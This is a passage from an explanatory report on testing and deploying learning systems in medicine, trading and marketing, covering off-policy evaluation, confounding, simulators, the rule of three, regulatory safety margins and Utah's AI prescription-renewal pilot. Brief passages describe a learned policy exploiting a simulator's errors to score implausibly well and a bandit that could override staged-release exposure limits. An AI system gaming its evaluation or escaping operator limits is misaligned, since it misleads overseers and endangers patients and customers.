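A lower bound on performance can also help decide when to release a new policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which keeps the current policy in use while it trains a new one on the resulting records. After each decision, SEA compares the lowest plausible performance of the new policy with the highest plausible performance of the current one.

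Suppose the current policy's success rate is estimated at 57–63%, and the new one's at 61–71%. SEA keeps the current policy because the ranges overlap. If more data narrow the new policy's range to 64–70%, SEA switches to it. The new policy's decisions then produce records of actions that the old policy rarely chose, and these records may justify another change.

If each bound has a 5% chance of error, the theorem gives at least a 90% chance, at any given time, that SEA will not switch to a worse policy. But SEA trains and checks the new policy on the same records, so the 90% figure is not strictly guaranteed. In tests with simulated feedback, Jagerman and colleagues saw no switches to a worse policy.

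SEA can also be too cautious. In one set of tests, simulated users clicked almost at random on search results, and SEA never replaced the current policy in 10 million rounds. This caution helped on one dataset, where SEA ended with a ranking score of 0.64 and an ordinary online learner with 0.60. On another dataset it hurt, because the ordinary learner reached 0.40 while SEA stayed at 0.32.

A version of SEA that compared simple averages, without bounds, was just as safe in these tests and often learned faster. The bounds therefore added little when data was plentiful and the system knew the exact probability of each action. They would matter more when data is scarce, as in a hospital with ten relevant patients.

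### Why sequences use up the data

When treatment involves several decisions, the weights for each decision multiply. If doctors choose the new policy's action half the time, a hospital stay with 13 decisions has a one-in-8,192 chance of matching the policy throughout. Even with 80% agreement, about 5% of stays would match.

In Gottesman and colleagues' study of sepsis records, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy would have given. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13. A policy that always took the doctors' most common action still matched only 167 patients.

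A dangerous policy can look good when it is judged by the few patients whose treatment matched it. In one analysis, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform every other policy, because the patients who received neither were less ill to begin with.

A simpler check also failed. Researchers sometimes plot death rates against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose the system recommended, and take it as evidence for the system if deaths are lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the pattern can appear even when the advice is worthless.

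Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses similar to those doctors give, and a second model choose among eight proposals. They estimated that the system would score 0.214 higher than doctors on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. But the estimate had an effective sample size of only 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight.

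The system also scored better under another estimation method, but that method used the same fitted predictions, so this is weak confirmation. One comparison policy scored 1.14, which is higher than it would have scored if every patient had survived. Even a model trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of about 2.5, because small differences at each step add up over a whole stay.

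At a second site, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with local practice so that they could make a more reliable estimate from the records. They also tested a version that replaced the language model with a numerical model. Its effective sample size was at least 173, in groups of about 190 patients, but choosing among eight proposals no longer brought a clear improvement. The policy at this site set only vasopressor doses, so the results from the two sites are not directly comparable.

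Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what doctors already do and evaluating policies that allow several doses instead of one. These precautions make the estimates more reliable but limit the hospital to evaluating modest changes.

### When the records omit the reason for a decision

Importance weighting assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the result. Suppose a group of patients have similar records, but half of them are frail and nobody has recorded this. Frail patients have a 50% chance of survival and the others 90%, whatever dose they get. Doctors can see who is frail, and give a high dose to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others.

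The survival rate is then 82% among patients who got the high dose and 58% among those who did not. The high dose seems to save 24 more patients in every 100, although it has no effect on survival. More records would make this wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

These errors can multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a hidden cause makes each weight 20% too high, the combined weight after 13 decisions is almost 11 times what it should be. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a little hidden influence on each decision can heavily bias the result.

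Researchers have been able to calculate useful limits on the error in estimates made from past records when a hidden cause affected only one decision. For example, an undiagnosed heart condition might delay a sepsis patient's first antibiotics, after which staff follow a standard protocol. But a hospital would have to use medical knowledge to justify assuming that only one decision was affected, because the records cannot confirm it.

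Marketing offers a rare chance to measure such errors. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) examined 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, which showed how much the advertisements increased each kind of response. They then set the control groups aside and tried to recover the same effects by comparing users who had seen an advertisement with similar users who had not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

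| Response | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate without the control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% |

Facebook uses details of each auction to show advertisements to people who are likely to respond, but it does not normally keep those details. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the statistical method. An older matching method was even less accurate, with estimates of 173%, 176% and 64%.

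A recorded cause can also distort an evaluation. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to evaluate a policy for preventing blood clots. The policy at first appeared better than doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002). But its reward depended largely on patients' disability after three months, which partly reflected how ill they had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the gain fell by three-quarters and the p-value rose to 0.291.

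The correction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee estimates this at no more than 27%, too little to explain the drop. The original result had scored well on a standard check for hidden causes because that check does not test for bias in the reward itself.

A system that makes random choices and records their probabilities avoids most of this trouble, because analysts then know how each action was chosen. Oralytics did this with its prompts. But someone must first let the system experiment on people, which is what the hospital wanted to justify.

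### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator lets a learner make its early mistakes safely. It can also expose serious faults, such as a pump that repeats a dose when a glucose reading arrives late, or a bidding program that spends a day's budget in a minute. A fault in simulation is a good reason to stop, but a run without faults is a weaker reason to go ahead, because the simulator may leave out whatever would go wrong in practice.

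A learner can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Gottesman and colleagues built a model of sepsis patients from records and used it to score a learned policy. Doctors' actual treatment scored about 30 points, and a score of about 50 would have meant that no patient died. The learned policy scored about 70 in the model, as if it could save everyone and cut the average stay by more than half.

Even moderate errors can matter when the safe range is narrow. If the simulator behind the insulin adviser RL-DITR predicted a glucose level of 6.0 mmol/L and was off by a typical amount, the true level could be about 3.9, the bottom of the target range.

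A digital twin is a simulator fitted to a particular patient or machine and updated as new readings arrive. It can capture individual differences, such as how quickly someone's body clears a drug. But if a patient has only taken between two and six units of insulin at a time, their data contain no direct evidence about a 12-unit dose, so the twin's prediction for that dose depends on its designers' assumptions.

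The best check on a simulator is to compare its predictions with real results, which is how Alibaba's researchers discovered that theirs was misleading. A hospital could do this for doses it already gives, but a good match would not show that the simulator was right about doses the hospital has never given.

### The limits of shadow deployment

A shadow deployment is a good test of whether a system receives the right data, responds in time and makes sensible recommendations for current patients. It also shows how often those recommendations differ from current practice, but not what would have happened if people had followed them.

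Suppose a hospital runs a dosing system in this way for 1,000 patients, making one decision for each. The system agrees with the doctors in 900 cases, and 810 of those patients survive. It disagrees in the other 100 cases, and 80 of those patients survive on the doctors' doses. Overall, 89% of the patients survive. If the hospital had used the system's doses, the survival rate could have been anywhere from 81%, if all 100 patients in the disputed cases had died, to 91%, if all had lived.

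A low rate of disagreement therefore limits how much harm or good the system could do, at least among similar patients. A hospital that wants to know whether the system's doses are better in the cases of disagreement will have to try some of them.

A shadow deployment is less informative when treatment takes several steps. Once the doctor gives a different dose from the one the system recommended, all the system's later recommendations are for a patient whose condition reflects the doctor's choice.

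A learning system also cannot explore in shadow mode, where doctors make the decisions. It can learn from the results of those decisions, but these are no different from ordinary records. Its early phase of exploration begins when people start acting on its choices.

### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm

Eventually a developer may have a series of real cases without any serious harm. The "rule of three" shows how much reassurance this provides. If each case has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

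(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small risks, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases without harm | Highest plausible risk per case |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true risk may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean record alone cannot show this. A hospital that treats 250 suitable patients a year would need 120 years without harm to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000. If one patient were harmed in that time, the upper limit on the risk would rise to about 1 in 6,300.

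The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If 250 treatments involve only 25 patients, and each patient either tolerates every dose or none, there are just 25 independent cases, and the limit is about 11% instead of 1.2%. Similarly, 250 trading days without a large loss may all come from one calm market and provide little evidence about a crash.

Staff must also detect every harm. If they notice only half, the risk could still be as high as 2.4% after 250 apparently clean cases. An injury that takes a year to appear will not show up in a three-month trial.

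Finally, the system must stay the same, which is a particular problem for systems that learn. A system that changes after every result may have handled 250 cases with 250 different policies, so its clean record is weak evidence about the policy it will use next. Its developers could lock and test each version separately, but they would need a new series of cases each time.

This is less of a problem for a pump that starts learning afresh with each user, because the way it learns stays the same even though the doses change. Developers can treat each person's whole first month as one case. If 250 new users complete that month without serious harm, the upper limit on the risk of serious harm in the next user's first month is 1.2%, provided that user is similar to the others. A system that pools everyone's data, as Oralytics did, goes through its early phase only once per deployment, so that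 phase counts as a single case however many people take part.

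## The safety margins that regulators and operators require

Tests before release can miss rare harms, so regulators and operators also restrict what a new system may do and how many people it may affect. The safety margin is the gap between what they allow and the point at which they expect harm. Trading firms face the most binding rules, although each firm chooses its own numerical limits. In medicine, most margins are either recommendations or conditions that a regulator negotiates for a single product. Marketing companies mostly set their own margins. Regulators designed few of these rules for systems that learn while in use.

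### Five kinds of margin

| Kind of margin | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller actions | a first human dose at a tenth of the level that animal tests suggest is safe | recommended |
| Exposure limits | caps on the orders and holdings of a new trading algorithm | binding in the EU and UK, but firms choose the caps |
| | a new web page that only 1% of visitors see at first | voluntary |
| Supervised first cases | a physician's approval of every AI prescription renewal for the first 250 patients | binding on one company in Utah, by agreement |
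| | "L-plates" for medical AI in the UK | proposed |
| Pre-approved changes | an FDA-reviewed plan for updating a medical device | optional for the maker |
| | changes that a provider fixes in advance under the EU's AI Act | law, but not yet in force for high-risk systems |
| Evidence thresholds | a rule that stops a release if sales fall by more than a set amount | voluntary |

Taking smaller actions limits the damage from each mistake, and limiting exposure reduces the number of people it can affect. Drug trials do both, because a dose that seems tiny in theory can still be far too high.

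### The first human dose

The developers of a new drug have to choose its first human dose without any human results. FDA guidance from 2005 describes the customary method for trials in healthy volunteers. Developers find the highest dose that did no significant harm to animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor that is normally 10:

maximum starting dose = (harmless animal dose / species factor) / 10.

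Suppose rats tolerate 62 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The species factor for rats is 6.2, so the human equivalent is 10 mg/kg. A safety factor of 10 then limits the first volunteers to 1 mg/kg, or 70 mg for someone who weighs 70 kg. The FDA's guidance recommends a larger safety factor when the possible harm is severe, irreversible or hard to detect early. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can block a trial it considers unsafe.

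Even a wide safety margin can fail if a drug acts differently in people than in the animals used to test it. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, which no person had taken before. The dose was about a five-hundredth of one that monkeys had tolerated. But the drug activated human immune cells in a way that it did not in monkeys, and all six men became critically ill within hours. They all survived. Staff had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, which was too soon to see how one man reacted before treating the next. European guidance now recommends treating one person first and waiting before treating anyone else.

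A dosing system could not use the tenfold factor unchanged, since a tenth of the usual insulin dose would be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes. A closer equivalent would limit how far each dose may move from one already known to be safe for that patient, much as Alibaba's SORL limited its bids. The London trial suggests also pausing between the first patient and the second, in case a step the system treats as small is in fact too large.

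### Approving changes in advance

A medical device maker normally has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to a product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the maker submits a plan setting out the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new submission for each.

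For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it every quarter and release the new version only if it catches at least 65% of cases, the minimum that Afdideh and colleagues used in their exercise. Such a plan suits a system that its maker retrains periodically. If a pump revised its dosing rule after every reading, nobody could list the changes beforehand, so the maker would have to describe the range of allowed changes and build in an automatic check that keeps the rule within it.

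The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change is not substantial if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. Like IMDRF's draft, the Act also directs providers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will distort the system's later inputs.

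These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a learning system may lose or how many people it may affect.

In August 2026 the FDA published a paper on whether monitoring after release could replace some of the evidence it now requires beforehand. This could work for harms that appear quickly and that doctors can reverse. For other harms, the missing evidence would come from injuries to the first users. Suppose a device seriously injures one user in 1,000, and 50,000 people start using it in the first month. It will have injured about 50 people by the time its maker reviews that month's reports. With a cap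 of 1,000 users it would injure about one, but there would also be a 37% chance that it injured nobody, in which case there would be no warning before the cap was lifted.

In September 2026, a UK commission proposed that medical AI should carry "L-plates", named after the signs that British learner drivers display while an experienced driver supervises them. The proposal is not law. The comparison fits a locked system, which does not change in use and could drop its plates after passing a test. A system that keeps learning would change after the test, so a regulator would also have to decide which changes require it to carry the plates again.

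### How Utah's prescription pilot works

The most detailed public example of supervised first cases is in Utah, where people have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI system made by Doctronic since January 2026. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah's AI office can temporarily relax rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Companies largely propose their own safeguards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to outline the phases and benchmarks of their pilots and to provide any evidence that the product will work.

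Doctronic's evidence was limited. Its main study, written by company scientists, compared the system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations and found that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases. The study did not test prescription renewals. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

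The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health.

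The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew only the drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression and excludes controlled substances. The system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

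Supervision loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 250 | every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | the next 1,000 | every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some later accounts differ from the signed agreement, which sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total and requires physicians to review every renewal in the second phase. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 requests for each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase.

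The difference matters because 250 patients is a small number for so many drugs. If each of them renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 patients per drug before the system began to issue renewals by itself. By the rule of three, if none of the 250 patients were harmed, the risk per patient could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were harmed, it could plausibly be as high as 0.24%.

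The agreement lists measures for phase one, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no minimum passing score for any of them. The state can, however, end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must report every month and tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns of.

By phase three, a mistake could go unnoticed for some time. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 3% of them are inappropriate. Physicians who review 5–10% of all renewals would expect to see two or three of the 30 inappropriate ones, and those patients might already have taken the drug.

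### Whether Doctronic's system learns

The pilot does not show what happens when an AI explores. There is no evidence that Doctronic's system changes after each case, or that it renews a doubtful prescription to see the result. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company never uses patient data to train AI models.

People can still change the system between cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into AI training, which seems to conflict with the company's statement about patient data. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious.

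Any such change weakens the evidence from earlier patients. If the company loosened the system's rules after patient 200, only the last 50 patients in phase one would have tested the version that goes on to phase two. The agreement does not require the company to restart the count after a change. Such a requirement would be even more important for a system that truly learns.

### The first results

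Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed a new laboratory test. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%.

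Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six or seven that the first physician wanted to hold back. It also did not renew about nine that the physician thought it could have. Utah's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce that caution.

A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and in most cases disagreed with the first physician's request for more information. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, the figure Doctronic has since used in public. But this method could only raise the agreement rate, because the renewals that the first physician had approved were apparently not reviewed again. The 91% figure is therefore a better guide to how many renewals one careful reviewer would have stopped.

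Physicians also disagree among themselves, so a disagreement with the AI does not always mean that the AI was wrong. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. But all the reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent stomach ulcer, the reviewer might have had no reason to object.

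The safety record also needs careful interpretation. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found possible weaknesses by trying to misuse the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

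In phase one, however, a physician could stop a bad renewal before the patient received it. A clean record from that phase shows that the AI and the physician together were safe, but it is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The cases where the physician stepped in are more informative because they show which renewals would have gone through without supervision.

### The licensing board's objections

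The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's physicians, had signed the agreement, but the medical board that advises it learned of the pilot only after the launch. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

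The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It also stated that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that phase two would begin only after the system had proved consistently safe in phase one. This answered the board's worry about current patients but not about later ones, whose renewals no physician would see in advance.

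Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter margins for the riskier drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, along with similar drugs. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, newly started painkillers and planned surgery before each renewal, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these three drugs would also get only 30 days' supply at first, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

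The memo set similar conditions for long-term use of the steroid prednisone and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salt balance. The conditions on blood thinners and chlorthalidone suggest that the list included some drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the memo had argued earlier that the list was fairly safe because it excluded such drugs.

The office decided against requiring access to each patient's full medical record. It pointed out that pharmacists and online clinics often renew prescriptions without one, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. A strict requirement could exclude the people who would benefit most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a physician, and ask those who declined why.

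The board and the state disagreed about the baseline. The board compared the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal, while the state compared it with what often happens now, including renewals that a busy clinician barely reviews and treatment that patients abandon. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. That makes the state's comparison reasonable, but the pilot has not yet been shown to prevent any of those deaths. The office itself acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

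Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Liability gives the company a financial reason to keep its safety margins wide, though it does not directly prevent a bad renewal.

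### The pilot in late 2026

The state had acted on several of these points by the summer. Perrone reported in July that it had removed a heart rhythm drug from the list, and the State of Utah slides also mention clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on medical records. The AI office set up a working group with the licensing board and began an independent evaluation. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation and for publishing results, so the state has since addressed both at least in part.

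The pilot moved through its phases more slowly than one might expect from the patient counts. In July, Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months. The service received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites from a local news investigation.

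That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures may count different things, because a request can fail before the AI makes any recommendation, for example if the drug is not on the list or the system cannot confirm the patient's identity. Either way, people were still handling or turning away most requests nine months after the launch.

Federal law remains a separate problem, because a state can suspend only its own rules. Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts consider it a medical device that needs FDA approval. The company would not tell Perrone whether it had sought permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

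Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme. In October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). It also signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

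One of the three new pilots lets an AI write first prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI cannot do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla Health's system, which treats mild and moderate acne in adults. Physicians approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the AI issues them. They check the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after they are issued, and then review a sample every week.

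Nolla's first phase is less than half the size of Doctronic's, even though choosing a treatment is a bigger decision than renewing one. But its other margins are tighter, because the system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments from an approved list. A bad choice would probably cause irritation, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed.

### Limits on trading algorithms

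Financial regulators rely more on automatic limits than on human review, because a trading system can cause harm before anyone can review its orders. In the EU, rules known as RTS 6 require investment firms to set limits before they deploy a trading algorithm. Article 8 covers the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU. The requirements are binding and apply to algorithms that learn as well as to fixed ones.

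The rules let each firm choose the size of its limits. Article 8 by itself would not stop a firm from letting a new learner hold $1 billion worth of shares. A cautious firm might let the learner trade only one company's shares, buy at most 1,000 at a time and hold no more than $100,000 worth. If the learner could only buy, and only with the firm's own cash, it could not lose more than $100,000 on its holding at any one time, even if the shares became worthless. If it could also sell shares the firm did not own, the $100,000 cap would not set a maximum loss, because a share price can rise without limit.

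RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average during its 45-minute failure in 2012. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. But a kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake.

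RTS 6 also requires an automatic control. Once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. This would stop a learner that gets its results late from running a long series of identical trials before the first result arrived.

The testing requirements in these rules fit learners less well. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying it and again before any substantial update. A person who rewrites the code usually knows they have updated it, but a learner may change a little after every trade, and it is harder to tell when those changes have become substantial. Fixed limits on orders and holdings are more dependable because they apply no matter how the learner's policy has changed.

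In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors because of their price or size. As in Europe, each broker sets its own thresholds. The SEC accused Knight of breaking this rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

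### Softer rules for banks

Banks have more freedom in how they use models for decisions such as whether to grant a loan. In April 2026 US bank regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models, but it is not enforceable. It excludes agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, and generative AI, which produces content such as text, so it would not cover a chatbot that advised customers on loans. It might still cover a conventional credit-scoring model that learns from repayments.

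Lenders therefore still largely decide for themselves how large to make an experiment like Monedo's random loans. A cap on those loans limits the lender's loss, but protecting borrowers as well would take a second safety margin, such as a promise not to report defaults on trial loans to credit bureaus. A lender has little financial reason to make that promise unless a regulator requires it.

### Staged releases in marketing

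Online companies release most changes in stages, although no general law requires them to. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how the professional network LinkedIn does this. LinkedIn first releases a new feature to a small group, such as its own employees, and then to a growing share of users. If the early stages reveal no serious problem, it shows the feature to half of its users, because two equal groups allow the most precise comparison. Kuaishou released its bidding system HOBA in similar stages.

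A small first stage catches disasters but not modest losses. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, 3% of whom buy something, and shows a new page to 1% of all visitors. If a fault in the page blocks every purchase, the shop loses about 30 sales a day. If the page worked normally, the chance of 300 visitors in a row buying nothing would be about one in 9,000, so the shop can detect the fault within hours.

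Now suppose that the page works but reduces sales by 2%. By a common rule of thumb, the shop would need about 1.3 million visitors on each version to detect the difference reliably. At 1% of traffic, this would take three and a half years. To detect the loss sooner, the shop has to show the new page to more visitors. With half of the visitors on each page, the test would take 26 days, and the new page would lose about 780 sales.

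Companies also watch guardrail metrics, measures that a change must not harm even if it improves the company's target result. A shop that wants more clicks might use sales, complaints and page speed as guardrails. Airbnb's *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (2021) describes a system that flags an experiment for review if an important measure falls by more than a set amount. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, Airbnb released about 80% of them and stopped the rest.

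Some companies let software stop the most harmful experiments without waiting for a person. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing starts experiments on a small share of users and automatically shuts down any experiment that does serious damage. This protects customers at night and at weekends, when nobody may be watching.

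An automatic shut-off has to distinguish real damage from random variation. If it checks each hour's sales separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 71% chance of shutting down a harmless page on its first day. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets real losses continue for longer. LinkedIn's method uses a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks and compares the likely damage with the level the company has decided to tolerate.

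A learner that controls its own traffic can undermine a staged release. A bandit that finds a promising page may send most visitors to it within a day, before slower guardrail metrics, such as returned goods or cancelled subscriptions, can show a problem. The operator therefore needs to enforce the exposure limit in separate software that the learner cannot change. The same software can restore the old page when a guardrail fails, so that the shut-off does not depend on the learner detecting the failure.

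## How violations halt deployments and whether the risk blocks adoption

An automatic shut-off needs a rule for when to act, so someone has to choose a limit for the learner's results, decide how often to check them against it, and judge whether a fall below it is real or just chance. Operators who stop too readily will throw away good systems, but a bad system will go on doing harm if they wait for certainty.

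Fear of such harm has slowed the adoption of some learning methods. But in cancer trials, where the record is longest, a lack of training, time and convenient software seems to have slowed adoption at least as much.

### How repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a hospital compares a new dosing system with its standard one, and the two are equally good. Testing once for a difference at the usual 5% level carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing five times as results come in, and stopping at the first significant difference, raises that chance to 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives these figures and the stricter level that each test must meet to keep the overall chance at 5%.

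| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level required at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five unrelated tests would give a false alarm 23% of the time. The figure is lower here because each check includes all the earlier patients, so its result tends to resemble the previous one. But the risk keeps growing with more checks. It reaches 53% after 1,000, and someone who never stopped checking would be certain to see a false alarm eventually.

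Early results also swing widely. Pocock applied his rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, with five checks of the results. At the first check, tumours had shrunk in 21% of patients on one combination and 45% on the other. At the third, the figures were 45% and 47%, and at the last, 34% and 53%. The final difference had a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant with a single planned test. With five tests, the rule required 0.0158, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

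### Stricter limits at the start

Some trials require much stronger evidence at the first check than at the last. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of kidney support in intensive care, uses the O'Brien-Fleming method to set significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three checks. The extra checks raise the number of patients needed only slightly, from 546 to 560.

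This method makes it hard for an early fluke to end a trial. It also makes it harder to stop for real harm early on, when a learner tends to do worst. A hospital might therefore set a looser limit for signs of harm than for signs of benefit, and accept more false alarms.

Online companies face the same choice far more often. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule designed at Meta. From an experiment's fifth day onwards, the rule estimates each day how likely the experiment is to have succeeded by its final day. The company launches the change if the chance is high enough and abandons it if the chance is low enough. On about 2,000 of Meta's experiments, the rule reached a decision in 8 days on average, compared with the usual 14.

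The guarantee depends on people obeying the rule. If staff keep collecting data after a signal to abandon a change, the change gets more chances to look good by luck, and the limit on false successes no longer holds. If they delay a launch, they mainly lose time. Perini and colleagues found that experimenters often hesitate in this way, and recommend letting software carry out the decision unless a data check chosen in advance fails.

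### Alarms for systems with no end date

A learning system in permanent use has no final check, so its operator needs an alarm that stays reliable however long it runs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes one that checks results in batches, such as a week's cases, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit.

A bet shows how this is possible. Imagine a gambler who doubts a hospital's claim that its system helps 70% of patients. The gambler starts with $1, which grows by a third each time the system fails to help a patient and shrinks by a seventh each time it succeeds. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because

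0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1.

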